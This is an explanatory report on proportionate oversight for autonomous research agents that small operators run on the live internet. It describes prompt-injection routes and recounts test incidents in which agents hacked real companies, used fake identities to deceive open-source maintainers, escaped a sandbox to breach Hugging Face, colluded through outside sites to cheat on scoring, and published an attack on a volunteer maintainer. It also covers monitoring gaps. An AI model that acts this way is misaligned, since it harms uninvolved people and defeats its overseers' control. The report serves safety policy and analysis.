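# Internet access for autonomous research agents at universities, small labs and among hobbyists: what oversight is proportionate

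## What is a research agent, and what can it do once it is online?

A research agent is an AI model connected to tools that carries out a research task over many steps with little human direction. The tools let it search the web, open pages, run programs, log in to accounts and send messages. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and can stop it. In this report, small operators are universities, startups, nonprofits and hobbyists, as opposed to companies that train the most capable models. Small operators now run agents on the live internet, often without a security team or anyone who reviews the plan first. A third party is a person or organisation that has not agreed to take part but is affected by what an agent does online, such as the owner of a website it visits or a scientist it emails.

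How much oversight small operators need is an open question, and three older practices offer possible models. In ethics review, a committee (in the US an institutional review board, or IRB) examines research on human subjects before it starts. Biosafety levels are four sets of laboratory practices and barriers that get stricter as the biological hazard grows. A robots.txt file lists the pages that a website's owner asks automated visitors not to fetch, and compliance is voluntary. Calvano (2025) reports in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that 94% of 12 million sites had such a file with at least one instruction.

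### A model in a loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so an ordinary program carries out the actions it requests. The program sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a final answer or a request in a fixed format, such as a search for certain keywords. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back, repeating this until the model gives a final answer or the budget runs out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it chooses the next action within some stage of the research, which excludes a chatbot that a person prompts one step at a time.

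Most research agents also have a memory, a file or database where the program keeps notes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In Anthropic's research system, which the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog, a lead agent saves its plan to memory in case the running text passes 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and the program cuts it short. The lead agent then splits the question into subtasks and gives each to a subagent with its own instructions. The last component is credentials, the passwords, keys and login sessions that let an agent act under somebody's name. An operator can supply these in several ways, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares chatbots linked to a user's accounts, agents on the user's desktop and agents that operate a browser.

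Suppose a doctoral student asks an agent to review recent work on cheap soil-moisture sensors, rerun the analysis in the most relevant paper and ask its author about anything missing. The agent writes a plan, runs a search that returns forty titles and opens a dozen. One is behind a paywall, so the agent signs in through the university library with the student's password. It downloads the author's code from a public repository, installs the required packages and runs the code. The output doesn't match the published figure, and a calibration file seems to be missing. The agent emails the author about this from the student's address.

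The author, a third party, may now spend an hour looking for a file. If the mismatch arose because the agent installed the wrong version of a package, the author will have wasted that hour, and the student may never learn why the reply was so curt. In the agent's loop, the email was just another tool request, in the same format as the first search. The person who set up the program has to supply any rule for handling emails more carefully.

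Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how much control a person gives up. In a multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the top of the scale, the model writes and runs new code. They argue that risk to people rises along this scale and that nobody should build agents able to write and run code beyond predefined constraints. Many research agents routinely write and run code, so the constraints matter a good deal. One constraint is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other systems. Another is egress control ("egress" is outgoing traffic), a technical limit on which outside addresses a system may contact and what it may send them. The strict version is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations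 with everything else blocked.

An agent's autonomy is also a poor guide to its effect on third parties, which depends more on who and what it can reach. An agent that invents its own programs inside a sealed sandbox can hardly bother anyone outside, while a much simpler one with a mailing list can bother thousands of people.

### Why researchers want live access

A research agent needs internet access to find papers published after its model's training ended, since a literature review without them is of little use. It also needs to download packages from public servers to run its code. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) cites an early example, Coscientist, which combined internet and documentation search with code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks. People who study agents also have reason to test them on real sites, which change, time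 out, require logins and contain hostile text, because a mock-up contains only the problems its builder thought of.

These reasons don't all justify the same amount of access. A stored copy of the web would be enough for much of a literature review, and installing packages requires access only to a known set of sites. The argument for open internet access is strongest for realistic tests of agents, and testing organisations have had incidents while running such tests.

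### A ladder of access

Five kinds of access, in rough order of what can go wrong:

1. Search results supplied by a provider. The agent sends keywords and gets back titles and extracts, such as a list of recent sensor papers. Other people's servers may see nothing at all: according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent Codex by default searches an index that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch live pages. The worst plausible harm falls on the operator, whose review absorbs a false or planted passage, or whose query gives away an unpublished idea.

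2. Fetching any public page, for example a dataset's documentation. Requests now reach third parties, and they carry information outward. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, a website receives the full address that a visitor requests, and sites commonly log it. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent will read. The instructions might tell it to tack a study participant's name onto the next address it opens. So the worst harm to the operator is a leak of confidential data. For a third party it is an outage. Early versions of Anthropic's system, Willison relates, launched 50 subagents for simple queries and hunted endlessly for sources that did not exist. Fifty subagents making one request a second each would send 180,000 requests an hour, which could flatten a small archive.

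3. Downloading and running software, such as the packages in the sensor example. Whoever wrote the package gets to run code on the operator's machine. OpenAI, in its safety documentation for a Codex model, lists a leaked codebase, a hidden backdoor and the deletion of files among the possible results of prompt injection. On a campus network the worst case is a machine that an intruder then uses against others.

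4. Browsing while logged in, as when the agent reads a journal through the library. The site treats each click as the account holder's own. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types inside the user's browser, and concedes that this usefulness makes it a higher-value target. At worst, a planted instruction sends the agent into a mailbox or a patient database and the contents go to a stranger. A duller possibility is that the agent downloads articles in bulk and the publisher locks out the whole university.

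5. Write access: the ability to post, send, submit, buy, register accounts or otherwise change something outside the operator's own systems. The email to the author is the mild example. The worst cases include a false accusation sent to thousands of people in a researcher's name, or the destruction of records on somebody else's server.

The levels of access overlap. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report with a command hidden in it. An agent trying to fix the bug runs the command, which sends the latest note from the project's history to an attacker's server. The operator meant only to let the agent run software, but software with an open connection can send data as easily as fetch it. Without egress control, the operator has therefore also granted a fair amount of write access.

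### From reading to writing

Read access lets an agent retrieve pages and files without changing anything on another party's system. If the agent misreads something, the operator is usually the one affected and can discard the result. Mistakes in writing affect people who never chose the risk, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction in a list of 15 permissions for a fictional company. The main risk of reading is leaks, while writing creates risks of impersonation and persistence (something remains after the agent stops, such as an account or an altered setting).

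*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform for scientific computing whose agents can read logs, query documentation and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. They need the user's approval to submit a job or to write elsewhere in the home directory, where a change could loosen the agent's own permissions. This rule separates actions by whether their effects stay inside the project, which is slightly different from separating reading from writing, and probably better.

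On the web, the line between reading and acting is harder to find. Browsers and programs label each request with a method. GET retrieves a page, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE submit or change something. OpenAI lets operators restrict Codex to GET and two similarly harmless methods, HEAD and OPTIONS. This filter is sensible and easy to apply, but it allows some requests that have side effects and blocks some that only read. The confirmation link in a registration email is often a plain GET request, so opening it can activate an account. A complicated query to a small public database changes nothing but may still slow the service for everyone else. Meanwhile, some scientific databases accept searches only by POST, so the filter blocks them even though they only read data. A list of approved sites has a similar weakness. OpenAI's preset list for software packages contains about 70 domains,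 including github.com, where people download code and also publicly report problems with it.

So "reading is free, writing needs permission" works as a first approximation. Somebody still has to look at the particular sites.

### Who the small operators are

A university group is typically a professor and some students funded by grants. It has the most formal duties of the four, including grant conditions, data-protection law and rules on human subjects. Its campus has a security office and an ethics committee, but they may not know that the agent exists. A startup has engineers, investors' money and contracts with customers. It is subject to privacy and consumer law, but it rarely has an ethics committee and has a strong reason to ship quickly. Nonprofits vary the most. One that specializes in testing AI models may know more about agents than any university, while another has only one technical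 employee and a funder who wants results within months. A hobbyist has a computer and a credit card, is bound only by general law and the terms of the services involved, and has nobody monitoring the agent overnight.

Money and staff make the most visible difference in monitoring. OpenAI runs its own Codex agents under a managed policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Someone has to keep such a policy current, and a lab of four people may have nobody to spare. Codex also sends no activity records to a monitoring system unless the operator switches that on. Published research suggests that records are a low priority. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. This is weak evidence about what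 operators hold, since a group can keep traces without publishing them, but an outsider who wants to know what an agent did would often have to ask the group that ran it.

### Hosted and downloadable models

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Every turn of the loop passes through them, so the provider can record what the agent requests, refuse to continue and close the account. The provider sees only the commands that the model writes and the results that come back, not the rest of what happens on the operator's machine. This is the only outside supervision that many small operators already have, and a few companies control most of it. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 agents, found that most of them depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

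A downloadable model, usually called "open-weight", is a file of parameters that anyone may copy and run on their own machine or a rented one. Its developer can't see what the copy does or switch it off. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that the safeguards are also easy to bypass, because no one controls access. Researchers have good reasons to choose such models. They can keep interview transcripts on site, and they can rerun a result on the identical model in five years, whereas a provider may retire a hosted one. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the leading closed one on a widely used index, at 60% of the price.

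How far these models trail proprietary ones depends on how the gap is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the leading downloadable models on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached their scores. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months from January 2026, a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

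The lag looks somewhat longer for hacking, the skill that bears most directly on what an agent could do to other people's systems. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten. The two groups used different tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both put the time between a hosted model acquiring a dangerous skill and a downloadable one matching it at less than a year. Oversight that relies on providers to refuse requests or cut off access therefore gives only months of protection, and it doesn't cover operators who have already switched to a downloaded model.

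Cost does not keep small operators out either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, for roughly $1,000 each, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. The largest downloadable models need server hardware, which can be rented. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best AI available a year or less before.

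## What happened when testing organisations gave agents the open internet?

The best-documented cases of agents acting against third parties come from professional AI testing organisations and the companies that build AI models. In the summer of 2026, several of them discovered that agents being tested had broken into real companies or tried to deceive real people. Most of the tests measured hacking skill, which few small operators care about, but some incidents had much more ordinary causes, such as a connection someone had left open or a task with no solution.

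### The AISI incident

Britain's AISI measures hacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a hidden piece of data. In July 2026 it did 122 runs with seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 43 of the runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI deliberately connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools and work much as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally stop a model from helping with an attack. Ordinary customers can't do this, but AISI can because it is a trusted tester, and it does so to find out what a model could do at full strength. Neither choice was unusual at the time. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried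 to break out.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent did something on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of them were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It found a public open-source project that it wrongly connected with its task, and proposed a code change containing malware. It then looked up the project's maintainers, who decide which changes are accepted, and invented several identities to pressure them to accept it. When somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it from one account and backed up the denial from another. In its reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so that the second would look independent. It also emailed both maintainers under false names. Willison reproduces a summary of the episode from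 AISI's technical paper.

A maintainer refused the change. A member of the public became suspicious and ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly reach. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found these and used them. OpenAI (2026) gives a similar account of the two actions by its own model. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and put a server containing attack code on the open internet. The server didn't work, and AISI saw no sign that any outside system had contacted it.

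### Detection, causes and lessons

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI responded quickly, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. Staff then searched all 122 runs with automated tools and expert readers, and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind.

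AISI gives several reasons for what happened. The agents were persistent, and the task was hard. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds, though some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve it legitimately. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to follow runs in real time. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought such instructions necessary. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet.

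In response, AISI will set finer network controls on its cyber ranges and require a reason each time an agent is given internet access, rather than granting it by default. It will also monitor runs live and be able to block actions. It will design tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its assigned task, and will check that the intended solution works. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other tests; only the tests that asked agents to hack lacked them. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters.

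Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute takes much the same view. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she tells Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. She worries that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, replies in effect that the operators had not authorised these routes, and that similar behaviour across several developers suggests a problem that is hard to train away. Mitchell's account explains why the agents attacked something, but it explains less well why one of them spent many hours on a stranger's software project.

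### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

AISI later tested how common the behaviour is. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges with no connection to the real internet. Each challenge named a legitimate target and began with a record of failed attempts. The researchers checked whether the model attacked outsiders, such as the maintainers of open-source software.

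Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two later Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% and 0.3% of samples, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The choice of model therefore makes a large difference, even among models from the same company.

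The low figures may understate how badly the models would behave in real use. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and they may behave worse when they don't suspect one. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, rather than harm or the limits of the task, so it might go further where the obstacles are smaller. GPT-6 Astra's figure, however, may be too high, since in 89% of samples its reasoning stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

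In a second experiment, the researchers returned to the original incident and restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work, just before it submitted the malicious code. They added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such additions, the model continued the attack in every sample, although it usually said the attack would harm a real person when asked directly. The researchers then added a section saying not to attack, which worked far better than the facts had, but the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that all of these results concern hacking challenges and may not carry over to other work.

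### The tests at Irregular

Irregular is a startup that runs hacking tests for the large AI companies. In its exercises, an agent tries to steal a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a fictional company's network. In the tests it ran for Anthropic, the environment was supposed to be sealed, and Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

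Anthropic learned of this only by looking back. After OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six runs:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, because the fictional target shared its name with a working website. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model's reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.

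- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that the agent had never set out to attack, and the agent used that company's credentials to get further in.

- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise.

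The earliest of these dated from April, and the two companies that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

Anthropic at first blamed mostly the set-up, arguing that false information about their surroundings had led the models to mistake real systems for part of the test. It revised this explanation after a longer investigation found that Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed the run with even clearer signs, the model mostly carried on, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. The research model's decision to stop also looks less impressive now, because it continued the attack in most replays. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. This second explanation is more believable because a company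 has little to gain from shifting blame from a contractor's set-up to its own product.

The same investigation found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, which a first pass narrowed to 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found nothing else of similar severity.

Other companies had used Irregular too. OpenAI said that one of its models broke into a real website after another accidental match of names. Ortutay records in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models on 5 August. On 18 September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Irregular's test environments had thus allowed models from four developers to reach outsiders' systems. Semafor's *Hacks put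 pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes the security expert Matthew Mittelsteadt, who calls keeping tested models offline a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, but whether others should do the same is disputed.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July concerned a test that the company thought was sealed. It was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could exploit known software flaws, with the usual safeguards reduced. The agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They gained access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Center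 for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that the models had been online for several days before OpenAI realised.

This case stands out for the number of agents involved. METR, an evaluation group that favours early outside inquiries of this kind, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages when each should have been working alone. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks, because the test's designers had not realised that some of the flaws could not be exploited. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

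### A university web tool, a chemistry wiki and a police form

Other incidents involved no break-in and look more like something a small operator could cause. *Rogue AI agents found using Canadian university web tools to communicate* (Sandle, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents went beyond the limits OpenAI intended by exchanging information through a University of Toronto web tool and other outside websites. In *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), Reuters counted more than ten further sites and judged that the activity was not hacking. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, the agents were restricted from posting on the web but used old community wikis and text-sharing sites to help each other cheat on a test.

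Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links for one another. They also traded more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, some of them about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The requests contained one user's access key and the agents' queries about FBI crime data. The university's public statistics page displayed all of it, so the agents had in effect published the key just by requesting a page.

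Questions about cancer rates and crime figures are normal work for a research agent, and here the third parties affected were a university and a schoolteacher. An equally ordinary mishap occurred at Anthropic, which had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Ortutay reports that on 18 July the agent filled in the site's form to say that it might have information about a case. The tip went to spam and never reached the police.

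### Sorting the causes

ComplexDiscovery warns against confusing an agent that exceeds its task with one that escapes its sandbox. Of the cases below, only the Hugging Face breach involved an escape.

| Case | How the agents got online | Trouble with the task | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Access granted by choice | In some runs, a faulty prompt ruled out any legitimate solution | AISI's general security monitoring |
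| Irregular, with Anthropic's models | Misconfiguration | In at least two incidents, the agent had trouble reaching its target | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Hugging Face | Failed barrier | Many agents had impossible tasks | Hugging Face |
| University of Toronto tool and other sites | Online, but under a restriction on posting | Not established | Outside researchers |

Of these causes, access that an operator chooses to grant is the easiest to remove, because the operator can withhold it. All 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests needed the live internet, so a narrower connection could have prevented them whatever the model's reasoning. To catch misconfigurations, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed. A small lab can do a basic version of this check in minutes by trying to open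 an outside page from inside the sandbox. Unknown flaws in a barrier are harder to guard against. If OpenAI could not build a sandbox that held, a doctoral student won't either, but the student is also unlikely to run tens of thousands of agents against it.

Research operators seem most likely to overlook unsolvable tasks as a cause. Anthropic now tells its testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution, which is possible for someone writing a puzzle but not for a scientist with an open question. The dataset may not exist, or the published result may be wrong, and an agent that keeps searching for a way to succeed is then in the same position as the agents that attacked outside systems. Operators can, however, give an agent an acceptable way to fail. In the fourth Anthropic incident, the model broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

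In most of these cases, the organisation relied on instructions to restrain its agents. AISI left out an instruction it later wished it had given. Anthropic gave its models a false statement, which was probably worse, because an agent that has been told there is no internet has reason to treat a real company as part of the test. Anthropic now wants limits written as commands ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions. That takes almost no effort and, to judge by AISI's simulations, helps a good deal, but OpenAI's agents posted on wikis despite a restriction on posting. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had too little in place in case that layer failed.

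### Why the two rates can't be compared

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic's first review found 3 incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 0.002%. AISI's reported rate was nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's.

Part of the gap comes from comparing incidents with runs. The three incidents involved six runs, and counting runs on both sides cuts the ratio to about 1,900. A bigger problem is that the agents' access differed. Every agent at AISI had the open internet, while Anthropic's total includes all the runs in which Claude could have obtained it, and many of those agents may never have come near an open connection. If 1,000 of them did, a number chosen only for illustration, six bad runs would be a rate of 0.6%.

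The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, whereas AISI's 19 actions include sending messages and registering accounts. Few of AISI's cases would have met Anthropic's definition, because the most serious attempts in AISI's tests failed. AISI had experts read the records of a small batch, while Anthropic relied on an automated search that missed an incident.

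AISI's 8.2% averages over very different models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions fell within one run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs. The rates are therefore 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of 44 for the remaining five models. Even these figures are shaky. The runs were not independent, as some agents picked up accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Neither organisation's rate estimates how often a small operator's agent would misbehave.

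### How far the evidence reaches small operators

There are good reasons to discount these cases. In the worst of them, the agents had instructions to hack and no filters to stop them. A small operator who rents a hosted model gets such filters by default and usually cannot remove them. Anthropic tested its safeguards against its three main incidents and found that the cyber classifiers on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The length of the runs may also matter, since each run in Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, far more than a typical literature search needs.

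That reassurance depends on the provider, so it doesn't extend to operators who run downloaded models. Cyber classifiers are also built to recognise cyberattacks, so they are unlikely to block an edit to a chemistry wiki or a note to the police. A research agent has many more chances to do something of that sort than to attack a software registry. These milder cases are probably the better guide to what small operators should expect, but nobody has published a rate for them.

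Small operators fall furthest behind testing organisations in monitoring. AISI had a security team that saw odd traffic and colleagues who could read the agent's records within minutes, and few small operators have either. Even AISI's monitoring reacted to Tor traffic, which is conspicuous, but not to the fake accounts or the emails. Having a second model read the records afterwards is cheaper, but Anthropic found that monitors of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the agent's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Small operators also can't afford a proper investigation. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of donated computing credits to study the Hugging Face breach. Even when professional testers were in charge, the victim or an outside researcher sometimes raised the alarm. A small operator would depend on such people much more, and they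 can only help if they can work out whose agent it was.

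## What have agents run by academics, nonprofits and hobbyists done online?

In the best-documented cases involving small operators, agents bothered people by publishing and sending things rather than by breaking into companies. A hobbyist's agent attacked a volunteer programmer's reputation, and a nonprofit's agents emailed strangers. A university lab gave its agents similar freedom but invited colleagues to be the targets. The hobbyist and the lab both used OpenClaw, a free program that lets one person keep an agent running day and night and that spread rapidly in early 2026.

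### OpenClaw and the always-on agent

OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, runs on the user's own computer or a rented one. It connects a language model of the user's choice to tools, memory and messaging services. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A timer called a heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist for anything that needs attention. A text file named SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and the program includes it in every turn. The agent can edit this file, so its instructions may change without the operator noticing.

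Nobody has a reliable count of OpenClaw users. Security firms count exposed installations, meaning those whose control interface anyone on the internet can reach. The designers meant the interface to accept connections only from the user's own machine, but a configuration mistake can open it. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports more than 21,000 exposed installations on 31 January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security firm SecurityScorecard then found 40,214 at 28,663 internet addresses. SecurityScorecard's count soon passed 135,000. Claw Times (2026) reports that in late March, Etay Maor of Cato Networks searched Censys data during an interview and got a count of almost half a million. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeated that number in August.

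The best figure, from CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), is 63,070 live installations on 31 March, down sharply from the February peak. Censys had probed each machine and recognised OpenClaw from its response. A looser search can pick up duplicates, old records and lookalikes, which may explain why Maor's number was about eight times as large.

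Even the lower figure is a poor measure of harm, since an exposed agent may never have bothered anyone and the count leaves out correctly configured ones. Exposure matters to third parties because whoever takes over an agent also gets access to its accounts. The US research nonprofit MITRE (2026) describes a security researcher who found hundreds of exposed control interfaces in January. The researcher could read the credentials for connected applications and gained full control of an agent's software container by chatting with the agent.

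Many OpenClaw users would struggle to prevent this. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) includes students among the people who often can't recognise a complex attack. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. OpenClaw has no central off switch and no way to send a fix to every copy, so users have to keep up with the updates themselves.

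### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and many scientists rely on it. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the proposal responded to a task labelled "Good first issue" and that the account showed signs of being an OpenClaw agent. Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the proposal because Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have.

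The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces part of it, including its complaint that he had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors". About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica had to withdraw its article about the dispute because an AI tool had invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. He thinks he was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents worked and had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists.

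The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) preserves the statement and Shambaugh's comments on it. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent was to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work so the operator could follow along without getting messages. When it reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and said they had responded to the first complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

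The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", as well as one not to be an asshole. Shambaugh points out that this is tame compared with the elaborate prompts people use to defeat a model's safeguards. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" was added, so the agent may have written the line itself.

It is uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Its GitHub record shows activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours into that period. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The long stretch of activity is good evidence that a human wasn't doing the typing, but weaker evidence that no human gave instructions, since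 the operator could have sent a message at any point.

No one could hold the operator accountable because no one could establish who it was. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. The operator had switched among models from several companies, so no single provider saw all of the agent's activity. Outsiders can examine only what the agent did publicly on GitHub. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. The operator's statement included an apology, which Shambaugh found half-hearted, but did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh now wants rules that make agents traceable to their operators and make the operators liable.

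The operator had taken one sensible precaution by running the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. This kept the operator's personal data from leaking but didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent needed only a blog and a GitHub account to reach him, and the operator had supplied both. Reading the post before it was published would have taken the operator a few minutes.

### Emails from the AI Village

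The AI Village is an experiment by Sage, a US nonprofit. Since April 2025 it has given a changing group of agents their own computers, internet access, Google accounts and a shared goal, and anyone can watch. Sage wants to know how well agents manage real tasks, including some that involve real people. The agents have raised $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park and recruited 39 people for an experiment they designed. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that staff had to stop the agents from misleading the experiment's participants about payment and ethics approval.

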